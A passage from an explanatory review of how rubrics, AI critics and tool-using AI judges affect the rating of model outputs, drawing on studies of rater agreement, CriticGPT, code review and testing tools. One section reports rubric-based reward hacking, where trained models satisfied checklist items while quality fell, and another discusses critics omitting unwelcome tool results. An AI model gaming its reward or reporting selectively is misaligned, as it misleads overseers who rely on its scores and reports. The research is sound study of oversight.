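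Raters can agree much more on other kinds of question. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators checked whether research reports by AI agents contained particular pieces of knowledge, and their kappa was 0.841 over 3,695 judgements. When experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) chose the better of two whole reports, their kappa was only about 0.41. The checklist doesn't explain the whole difference, because finding a statement in a report is easier than weighing up two reports. A report can also contain every required statement and still be misleading. HealthBench's criteria need more judgement, and the physicians disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about whether the model had sought enough context.

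The wording of the criteria explains little of the physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that which criterion the physicians were applying accounts for between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had labelled some conversations according to whether they were uncertain and why:

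| Type of conversation | Physicians disagreed in |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% of cases |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on how a model should handle a hard medical question, but not a patient who had left out important facts. Raters of the shop owner's refunds have the same problem. They can't learn what the shop owner wanted from a better-worded item, but they might from more context. Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Some may come from physicians who would answer differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas could not test this because no physician judged the same case twice, but they cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own verdict on only 53% of slides showing a borderline abnormality.

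### Rewriting the questions

Some checklist items are unclear. Five annotators in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) judged whether an AI agent had kept to the scope of its task. One marked 1 of 30 outputs as below target, and another marked 13. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people applied the same short rubrics to pictures of objects that blind people use. They agreed on 88% of labels for a Braille notetaker but only 64% for a guide cane. One of them, who had not taken part in the conversations behind the rubrics, read one criterion as forbidding any embellishment, which its designer had not meant.

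Disagreement can show which checklist items need work. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five AI models answer a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items about each of 38 scientific papers that experts had already assessed. The papers sort people into groups by how they change over time, for example after a trauma. The researchers then looked for items on which the models and the experts disagreed.

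One item required a paper to report the size of every group "for all models tested", meaning all the statistical models. The AI models often answered "yes" after finding the group sizes for one statistical model, while the experts answered "no" unless the paper gave them for all. The researchers split the item in two, one for the final statistical model and one for all those tested. They also replaced vague terms with concrete examples and removed follow-up questions that began with "if".

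After the researchers revised the checklist, agreement among the five models and the human expert rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 to 0.60. On two further sets of papers, about school achievement and delinquency, the revised list gave 0.60 and 0.61, but nobody had tried the old list on those. Part of the increase comes from how the researchers revised the list. They dropped four items, including one on which the models had matched the experts only about 10% of the time, and removing the worst items raises the average even if the others stay the same. They also converted the experts' old answers to fit the new items instead of collecting new answers. Ten of the fifteen pairs of raters consist of two models, so this kappa mostly measures whether the models agree with each other.

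Individual models also agreed more with the human answers. For GPT-5 mini, the best of them, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73. But the correlation between its ranking of the 38 papers by total score and the human ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41, while the other four models' rankings moved closer to the human one. A model can evidently agree more with humans on the checklist items and less on which papers are better.

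Clearer items can still improve ratings. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging health advice with specific yes-or-no items, and an AI evaluator's agreement with a panel of clinical experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. If the experts' judgement is a good reference label, this is evidence of greater accuracy, though only for an AI evaluator, not for people.

### Do reviewers with a checklist find more defects?

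Code review is a more direct test, because researchers can plant defects in a program and count how many of them reviewers find. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, hired 70 professional developers from an Indian software company and analysed the results of 67. Each developer reviewed three changes to a text editor: a small one with 3 defects and two large ones with 9 and 10.

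The first group worked without guidance. The second had a checklist of 18 items beside the code. The third had a guided version of the same checklist, which went through the program one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant code and showed only the items that applied to it. This group had to mark each item as checked before continuing. Every defect related to at least one item, but the items didn't reveal where the defects were.

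| | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, first large change | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, second large change | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Defects found, average over the reviews | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The differences in the average share of defects found could be due to chance. Some of the separate analyses did favor checklists. The guided checklist was significantly better than no guidance on the small change, and the ordinary checklist helped people find defects faster on the second large change. But with three changes, two kinds of checklist and several measures, a few results like these are not strong evidence. A few very slow reviewers also account for part of the guided checklist's extra half hour, since the median times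 were 42, 46 and 53 minutes.

Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided checklist did not help with complex changes because it limited people's own approach. This agrees only partly with earlier research. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*, a 2024 survey, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews and may reduce performance in simple ones, but in this experiment both kinds of checklist worked best on the small change.

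All three groups missed more than 90% of the defects on average. Most participants rarely reviewed code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. Experienced reviewers might benefit more from a checklist, or need it less. Still, the guided group ticked off items related to every defect and found hardly any. Some people may have ticked without looking, and others may have looked at the right line without recognising the fault. A checklist can at best prevent the first mistake. Recognising the fault takes more skill or another tool, such as a way to run the code.

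### Ticking too easily

Raters can also tick an item because part of it is true. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in AI judges that awarded points during training, using more than 53,000 cases in which a judge gave credit and three stronger models all refused it. In 36% of these cases, the item had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. Splitting items, as van der Kuil and colleagues did with the group sizes, should help with the first problem.

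A developer could also require evidence for every tick. This is probably worthwhile, since it lets someone else check the answer, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. The models in the study by van der Kuil and colleagues had to quote a supporting passage each time, and they still accepted group sizes for one statistical model as if those sizes covered all the statistical models.

When raters disagree on a checklist, it can be hard to tell who is too lenient. In *OCTAVE* (2026), human annotators and an AI judge checked the same requirements for computer games that models had built. The annotators passed 76% of the requirements and the judge passed 47%, with agreement between them (kappa) of about 0.26. Each game had only one annotator and there was no further check, so the annotators may have been too generous, the judge too strict, or both.

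### Training a model to satisfy the list

Faults that no checklist item covers become more serious when developers use the checklist as a training reward. The model can then raise its score by satisfying the items and neglecting everything else, much as models learned to pass tests without solving the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained small models on medical and science questions, using checklist scores as the reward. Three leading AI models then compared the medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost about one for relevance and overall quality, 0.85 for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness. A strong judge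 had awarded the checklist points during this training. When a weaker judge awarded them, overall quality fell more than twice as much.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A long answer that mentions everything therefore scores well. The data show only that longer answers and lower quality occurred together. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether retraining the models with more balanced rubrics would prevent the decline.

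*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern with a different check. Its medical model improved on the kind of criteria used in training but got worse on physicians' criteria left out of training. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that question. AI models did the judging in both studies, so people might judge the decline differently.

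Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random items at each training step so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the items during training in response to the model's mistakes. Raters can also give an overall verdict alongside the checklist, or answer an open question at the end, like the one that revealed harms outside Sparrow's rules. An overall verdict is worth keeping because the judges who worked without a checklist noticed a decline that the checklist scores had hidden.

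These remedies don't all address the same problem. If the shop owner's list had no item about exact halves, Program A would satisfy all four remaining items, and it would still satisfy the rest if some of those were left out at random. Someone would have to try 2.50, see the wrong result and add the missing item.

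## Should the human rater, an AI critic or an AI judge operate the tools?

Someone has to run the program with 2.50 as input, but it doesn't have to be the rater. An AI critic could run it and report the result to the rater, or an AI judge could run it and record a verdict without involving a person. Models with tools find many faults that people miss, but they also report faults that don't exist and misread results. Whether a person notices these mistakes depends on what that person can still check.

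| Who operates the tool | What the person sees | What the person can still check |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | The output for inputs they chose | Anything they have the time and skill to test |
| A critic that reports to the rater | The critic's comments, perhaps with its commands and their output | Each reported fault, by repeating the test |
| A judge that decides alone | Often only the verdict | A sample of verdicts afterwards, if the system keeps a record |

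A rater can quickly confirm a fault that the critic reports, as with the hint to try 2.50. If the critic reports no faults, the rater would have to start testing from scratch.

No study appears to have compared all three arrangements on the same answers. The evidence comes from separate experiments with critics and judges, mostly on code.

### CriticGPT, a critic without tools

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that commented on code without running it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

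1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug.
2. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs it contained.
3. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

Each comment referred to quoted code, which made the comment easier to check. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, and it tested whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT flagged the test because a folder whose name started the same way would also pass. A rater could confirm this by trying a file in `/safedir2`.

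The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about fifty minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. The choice of bugs did not favour the models, because the contractors who inserted them had to look for ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

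However, the models' critiques contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the human critiques. A critique with more comments was more likely to include a real bug and also more likely to include an invented one.

Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique they could edit wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented problems. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mostly helped by removing false alarms. They might have added more if they had written down their own findings before seeing the critique.

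CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because people saw critiques only for answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted critiques that were wrong.

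CriticGPT was far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the programs in these tests were short. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would produce a better model.

### What tools add to a critic

OpenAI's later code reviewer can run programs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-5 only the proposed change to a project, then let it read the rest of the project's files and run code. With this access, it found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved it further. The researchers added both kinds of access together, so the benefit of running code alone is unclear. But running code lets a critic test suspected faults and drop the false ones, and CriticGPT could not run code.

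Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then make a comment if it is more than about 21% likely to be right. OpenAI is willing to miss some faults so that developers keep reading the comments. When a model's checks only provide a training reward, OpenAI accepts more false alarms to catch more errors.

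Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. These figures leave out faults the reviewer missed, and they don't measure accuracy, since a developer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found a smaller share in Codex's code than in people's. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it may be worse at finding faults in its own work, but the two sets of faults may also have differed in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

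Newer benchmarks give some idea of how much such a review can miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents missed more than 20% of the bugs that people had found and fixed, and did worse on larger changes. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether reviews covered the issues people had raised about 184 code changes. Claude Code wrote 1,336 comments and people wrote 234, but Claude Code covered fewer than 40% of the issues. Both benchmarks count only problems that people found, so the agents got no credit for finding others.

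### When a critic has to write its own tests

A tool helps only if the critic uses it to test the right thing. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Django, a Python web framework. A search option was supposed to accept only True and False, so a coding agent added a check that the value was one of these two, along with a test. The program still accepts 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True, even though the change looks right. Running the program on 1 reveals the fault, but running it on a word or on 5 does not.

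Guo and colleagues had six AI models review 122 such changes, called patches. When GPT-4.1 saw an organised summary with unchecked notes about what might be missing, it rejected 69% of the faulty patches but also 62% of the correct ones. When it saw the results of the project's official tests, it judged every patch correctly. Those tests had also supplied the reference labels, so this shows only that GPT-4.1 could use a reliable result when it had one.

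Reviewers of new code usually don't have such tests, so Guo and colleagues built a system in which a model wrote a test for each patch. The system used the test only if the original program failed it, and sent unresolved patches to a small AI reviewer. It rejected 76% of the faulty patches and 66% of the correct ones.

Patches that failed their generated test were faulty 82% of the time, while those that passed were correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failed test can justify rejecting a patch but a passed test can't establish that it is correct. Even a failed test is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 70% of all the patches that changed any code were faulty. Failing the test raised the probability of a fault by only about 12 points, and passing left it about the same. The figures also seem to come from only about 20 patches, because the system's automatic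 checks settled just 36 cases, including about 15 in which the agent had changed nothing.

### Checks that software can do alone

Some checks don't need a model to interpret the result. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested CrossAudit, a system that combines fixed software checks with an AI auditor. One check compares every number in a scientific report with the file it is supposed to come from. It caught all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed, but none of another 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, though its explanation identified the actual fault in only 21.

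Automated arithmetic checks have the same limit. They would pass the wrong pre-tax price for the shop owner's jacket, because each calculation in that answer was right. For mathematical reasoning, some judges use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes one such system that first translates the reasoning into a formal language. The prover can then check the steps, but a mistake in the translation could make it check a different argument.

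Software checks and an AI auditor can catch more faults together than either does alone. In Dong's test on datasets with planted faults, the software flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The software raised no false alarms on the clean data, while the auditor flagged 2.9% of it.

The auditor raised many more false alarms on scientific code. When the task description opened with the whole research problem, it flagged 68.7% of correct programs over eight readings. It sometimes objected that a program for one step did not solve the entire problem. Describing the task as that one step reduced false alarms to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs the auditor caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A person reading the objections could have dismissed some of them immediately, while a system acting on the flags alone would have rejected the programs.

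For computer tasks, a fixed check can directly inspect the final state of a file or application. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge working from screenshots and logs matched them on 95. But fixed checks can be too rigid. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a task in which the data looked the same before and after, so a check for a change would have reported a failure. A judge that could also read the log recognised that the task had succeeded. This is one of three selected cases, so it doesn't show how often a judge corrects such mistakes.

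### A judge that chooses its tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that compares two answers in four steps:

1. A model decides which tools would help with each answer. It can choose a fact-checker, a code runner and a mathematics checker.
2. The chosen tools run. The fact-checker splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each. The other two tools write and run code.
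3. A model reads the tools' conclusions and picks the better answer.
4. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge without tools decides instead.

The researchers added this system to several ordinary judges. The table shows results for two of them, both based on GPT-4o. One had a simple prompt that asked for the better answer. The other, ArenaHard, had a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first.

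| Answers | Judge | Agreement with reference labels, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming puzzles | ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems | ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

The researchers had planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each of the 100 factual pairs. On these pairs, the better prompt improved the simple judge almost as much as the tools did. The tools added only two points to ArenaHard, or about two of the 100 pairs.

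Three human annotators judged the same pairs. They called 18% of them ties and agreed with the reference labels on 76.83% of the rest. Counting each tie as half right, as a coin toss would be on average, lowers their score to about 72%. The judges with tools did better, but so did ArenaHard without tools. The annotators were not experts, so this doesn't show that a judge would beat a trained fact-checker.

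The improvement on code is probably smaller than it looks. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs, while the correct ones were existing solutions to the puzzles. Models often favour text like their own, and without tools every judge chose the correct program less than half the time. Tools raised ArenaHard's accuracy from 38% to 72%, but part of that gain came from removing a bias that this choice of programs had exposed. On much easier programs, where GPT-4-style judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

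The mathematics results were mixed. One test used 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired its wrong answer with the correct one. Judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard judge did better without tools. This test puts a judge based on GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because it is likely to repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. RewardMATH is a fairer test because its 483 problems were not limited to ones GPT-4o had failed, and tools helped both judges on it.

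When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o standard search and code tools without their step-by-step system, its judgements did not noticeably improve. But GPT-4o was far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may need less guidance to use tools.

Some errors came from choosing the wrong tool. In some cases, the better answer refused a dangerous request, but the system ran the fact-checker on both answers and chose the more factual one. The researchers examined 30 failures with tools on subjects outside the system's main ones, and nine involved an unsuitable tool. A rater would probably notice such a mistake if they saw which tool had run.

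### Agents with tests and people without them

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a tool-using judge with experienced programmers at deciding whether a Python function does what a search engine user asked for. The judge was a group of agents based on DeepSeek-V3. One agent settled the clear cases by reading the code. For the remaining third, other agents wrote a test program, ran it, fixed problems such as missing software, and decided based on the results.

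On 1,000 pairs of searches and functions, the agents agreed with the reference labels 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for Python experts without tests and 88.3% for DeepSeek-V3 working alone. But three other experts made the reference labels by writing and running tests, so the comparison favours anyone who runs tests. It does not show that the agents would beat people with the same tool. The experts took about 34 minutes per pair with tests and 8 minutes without, while the agents took less than a minute.

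The tests helped only when they ran properly. When Gong and colleagues left out the agent that repaired the tests, accuracy fell to 85.4%, below what the model achieved alone. A test may fail because the function is wrong or only because some software is missing, and the agents apparently couldn't always tell which.

A rater might want to see the test as well as the verdict. In one example, the search asked for Python code that creates a folder if it doesn't already exist. The function being judged takes the path of a file and creates the folders above it. An agent tested it on `test_folder/sub_folder` and expected both folders to appear. The function treated `sub_folder` as a file and created only `test_folder`, so the agents rejected it. That is reasonable if the user wanted to supply a folder's path, but the function might have satisfied someone saving a file. A rater who saw only the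 verdict wouldn't know to question this choice.

### How judges misread their tools

AI judges usually predict people's votes better when they are shown execution results, but judges that collect their own results can misunderstand them. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge agents' work on research questions, files, databases and office documents. Judges with tools could open web pages or inspect the finished files.

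Tools raised the F1 score of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77 and that of GPT-5 mini from 59 to 72. F1 combines the share of accepted work that was correct with the share of correct work that the judge accepted. It can make a lenient judge look good. If half the work is correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 67. The separate error rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 are therefore more informative.

| Task | Wrong work accepted, without → with tools | Correct work rejected, without → with tools |
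|---|---|---|
| In-depth research | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

With tools, the judge rejected correct work much less often. But on in-depth research it also accepted more wrong answers, and on file tasks it still accepted about half of the wrong work. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss this. Both models are behind the best of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

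Shi and colleagues also sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's errors by cause. The model had misread a tool's output in 30% to 83% of errors, depending on the task, though some of these percentages are based on only a handful of errors. In most of the others, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The judge compared the files and found that one copy of each pair was still in the old folder. It recognised that a strict reading of the task required moving both copies, but called the agent's version "defensible" and accepted the work.

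In another case, an agent was supposed to rename a file to `answer.html` and never did. The judge searched for the file, found nothing and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of space before giving its final verdict, or the software may have misread the verdict. Anyone who read the judge's explanation would have noticed the contradiction.

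Guo and colleagues found that small AI reviewers sometimes rejected correct patches because they wrote that the official tests had failed, when the results they were given showed a pass. They recommend letting software act on a clear test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

### What the report leaves out

A model can also report its results selectively without intending to deceive. In the system built by Findeis and colleagues, the code tool may write and run several tests in several steps, but the model that picks the better answer receives only the tool's last conclusion. Suppose the tool runs Program A on ten prices and only 2.50 comes out wrong. If it concludes that the program "generally rounds correctly", the final judge doesn't receive the result for 2.50. The judges in AJ-Bench had a similar problem because a model summarised long web pages before the judge saw them,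 and a summary can omit the sentence that contradicts a claim.

None of these studies measured how often critics or judges leave out an unwelcome result. Researchers could do so by comparing the critics' and judges' reports with a full record of what the tools returned. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, already gives an answer the lowest faithfulness score if it ignores or contradicts a tool's result.

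More detailed reports would help a rater check the critic's work. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an agent that tries out a code change as a user would, then posts its commands, their output, screenshots and a verdict. The agent is also meant to report what it could not verify. A rater can repeat the listed commands, but can't tell from the report alone whether the agent left out others. It would be safer if ordinary software, rather than the agent, recorded every command and result.

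CrossAudit labels each finding as either verified by a fixed check or only raised by a model. It also stores a digest of the findings, a short code that no longer matches them if anyone alters them. The digest can show that the record is intact, but not that the auditor tested the right inputs.

### Who should make the final decision?

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when it is uncertain or the change is risky. Human reviewers did poorly in several experiments, which supports the criticism. However, like DeepMind's division of labour between people and AI, the proposal works only if the agent is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. In Guo and colleagues'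 main test, the small AI reviewer declined to decide on only 13 of the 85 patches that reached it, and it caused 19 of the system's 21 wrong rejections. A stronger reviewer might be better at declining to decide when it is likely to be wrong.

A person is most useful when the request is unclear. Dong examined 57 faulty programs that three families of AI auditors had all missed. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of them, the fault concerned behaviour that the written request had not settled. Running such a program won't show which behaviour was wanted. A human rater may not know either, but can ask the person who made the request or mark the case as undecided.

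This suggests letting a model look for revealing inputs, having software run the program on them and record the results, and leaving the verdict to the rater. APEL and TiCoder divide the work similarly when there are several candidate programs, and in fact-checking, showing people evidence without a verdict led to less over-reliance. But nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with people who rate a single finished program.

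## When is a tool worth the rater's time?

Running Program A, which rounded the shop owner's 2.50 down to 2, takes a few seconds, but checking it takes longer. Someone has to set up a safe place to run the program, and the rater has to learn how to use that setup, think of trying 2.50 and work out whether 2 is right. A developer could spend the same money on more raters who only read, so a tool is worth using only if it improves the verdicts more than those extra raters would.

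| Cost | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the tool | A 15-minute tutorial on unit tests | Each rater learns it once and then judges many items |
| Setting up an item | Installing a program's libraries, or writing tests for a request | One set-up can serve many raters, and many answers to the same request |
| Operating the tool | Running the tests, or opening a source | Software can do much of this |
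| Interpreting the result | Deciding whether 2 is the right output for 2.50 | Practice and clearer displays help, but the rater still has to do it for every item |

Practice does not necessarily make raters faster. In the first wave of DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, when nobody had an assistant, raters judged 25.2 sentences per paid hour. In the later waves they averaged 13.0 to 14.8. These figures don't isolate the effect of practice, because most later raters also had an assistant's output to read and two later waves left out the easier sentences. But any time practice saved was less than the time these changes added.

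### Time per rating

Suppose a rater needs L minutes to learn a tool and then judges m items with it. Setting up an item takes S minutes, and n ratings share the set-up. If operating the tool takes u minutes and interpreting the result takes v, the average time per rating is

T = L/m + S/n + u + v.

Suppose a rater spends 30 minutes learning a testing tool and uses it to judge 60 programs. Someone spends 40 minutes writing tests for a request, and 20 ratings use them. For each rating, running the tests takes one minute and interpreting the results takes four. The average time per rating is then 0.5 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 7.5 minutes. It would be 45.5 minutes if only one rating used the tests, and 5.6 minutes, mostly interpretation, if 400 did.

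Suppose also that raters who only read take 2.5 minutes and are right 75% of the time. The tool triples the time, so the alternative is to have three people read each program and take the majority verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84%.

By this calculation the tool must make a single rater more than 84% accurate.

### Why extra raters help less than that

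Five independent raters who are each 75% accurate would reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. DeepMind's raters were individually 75.1% accurate, but a majority vote over about 5.5 ratings per sentence reached only 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix. Raters tend to make mistakes on the same items, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

This effect can be strong. In an invented set of 100 items, 80 are fairly easy, and each rater gets them right 85% of the time. The other 20 are misleading, and each rater gets them right only 35% of the time. Average accuracy is still 75%.

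| Raters per item | Majority accuracy if all items are equally hard | Majority accuracy with 20 misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 80% |

A tool that triples the rating time has to beat 81% accuracy here, rather than 84%. With 101 raters, the majority is right on nearly all the easy items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so a tool that takes as long as 101 raters would only have to beat 80%.

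Tools also let raters combine their findings more effectively than by majority vote. Because anyone can repeat a failing run, the developer can reject a program as soon as one rater reports a failure. If each of three raters has a 50% chance of finding an input on which the program fails, this rule catches the fault 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50% for a majority vote. This works only if the raters choose their own inputs. Three raters who run the same tests will all miss the same bugs, so sharing tests saves time but makes the extra raters less useful.

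On the 280 sentences that were hardest for DeepMind's AI, evidence appeared to be a much better use of time than extra raters. A single second-wave rater with evidence was 73.3% accurate, about the same as the majority vote of unassisted first-wave raters (71.3%). At the average speeds of those two waves, one rating with evidence took about 4 minutes, while 5.5 ratings without it took about 13. The comparison is uncertain because the second-wave speed is an average over all ten groups, and some raters had gained practice between waves.

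Practice may have helped more than either. By the final wave, a single unassisted rater was right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, although raters may also have spent longer on each sentence.

### A debugging aid that helped only some people

A tool can point to the right place and still save little time. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) tested Tarantula, which ranks a program's lines by how likely they are to contain a bug. It ranks a line high if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do.

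In the main experiment, 24 graduate students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One bug made square blocks in Tetris rise when a player rotated them. The other made a library for reading structured text reject a valid file. Each student had the ranked list for one bug and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

| Bug | Average time with the list | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all who finished | 12:42 | 14:14 |
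| Tetris, the ten students who fixed both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| Text library | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference among the ten strongest students was statistically significant. Parnin and Orso chose this group after seeing how the students performed, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. They had expected the list to help more with the harder bug, but it made no clear difference there.

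The students spent most of their time understanding the fault rather than finding it. Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, but only one then stopped using the list. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. They saw a line of code with a score, but no values from the running program and no explanation of the score. In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the text library's faulty line from 83rd to 16th place in the list had no measurable benefit, though a group that small could have shown only a large benefit.

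However, the list may have improved the repairs. Several students without the list stopped the Tetris blocks from rising but didn't fix the cause. Nobody who used the list to fix the bug did this.

The students also received the list ready-made. To produce it for Tetris, the researchers had built software that recorded and replayed games, and had collected ten sessions. Parnin and Orso warn that collecting such data and marking which tests fail can take more time than the tool saves. S in the formula above was zero for the students, but it would not be for a developer who wanted to use the tool on new programs.

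### Generated tests that took too long to understand

Fraser, Staats and colleagues studied EvoSuite, which writes unit tests for Java programs, in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015). EvoSuite looks for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible and records whatever the program does as the expected result. Given Program A, such a tool might write a test that expects 2 for an input of 2.50. The program would pass, so the tester has to notice that the test should expect 3.

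In two experiments, 97 people, mostly students, tested small pieces of software with five planted bugs each. They had an hour for each piece. In the second experiment, everyone tested one piece by hand and another with EvoSuite. The table shows the averages. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point.

| Software | Branches tested, by hand → with EvoSuite | Bugs found out of five, by hand → with EvoSuite |
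|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | 19% → 82% | 0.58 → 0.33 |
| Fractions | 82% → 83% | 1.17 → 1.92 |
| Document types | 27% → 81% | 1.00 → 0.83 |
| Lists of numbers | 50% → 79% | 0.08 → 0.75 |

People using EvoSuite, which generates tests automatically, tested far more of the code than people writing tests by hand in three of the four cases, but none of the differences in bugs found was statistically significant. Only 12 people tested each piece of code with each method, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. In the list software, adding a number immediately caused an error. That may have made it hard for people to write tests by hand, whereas EvoSuite generates tests without relying on assumptions about how a list should behave.

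In the first experiment, the generated tests would have exposed an average of three bugs in the command-line software if testers had corrected every wrong expected result, but the testers found an average of 0.38. Fraser and colleagues estimate from the fractions software that people spent about three minutes understanding each generated test. At that rate, the 36 tests that people typically ended up with for the command-line software would take almost two hours to understand.

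Testers were also reluctant to delete bad tests. Because of a set-up fault in the first experiment, many of EvoSuite's tests for the document software expected an error that never occurred. None of the testers reported the fault. They deleted some of these tests but spent much of their effort on the rest.

TiCoder also asks people to judge generated tests, and its users chose the correct program much more often than people without it. One likely reason is that TiCoder users judged only two tests, each chosen to distinguish between the candidate programs. EvoSuite chose tests for code coverage, so many of them had nothing to do with the planted bugs.

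Both older studies used tools that could not explain their results. A late-2026 language model could explain why a line looks suspicious or point out which expected result seems wrong. The tester would spend less time interpreting results, but would then have to check or trust the explanation.

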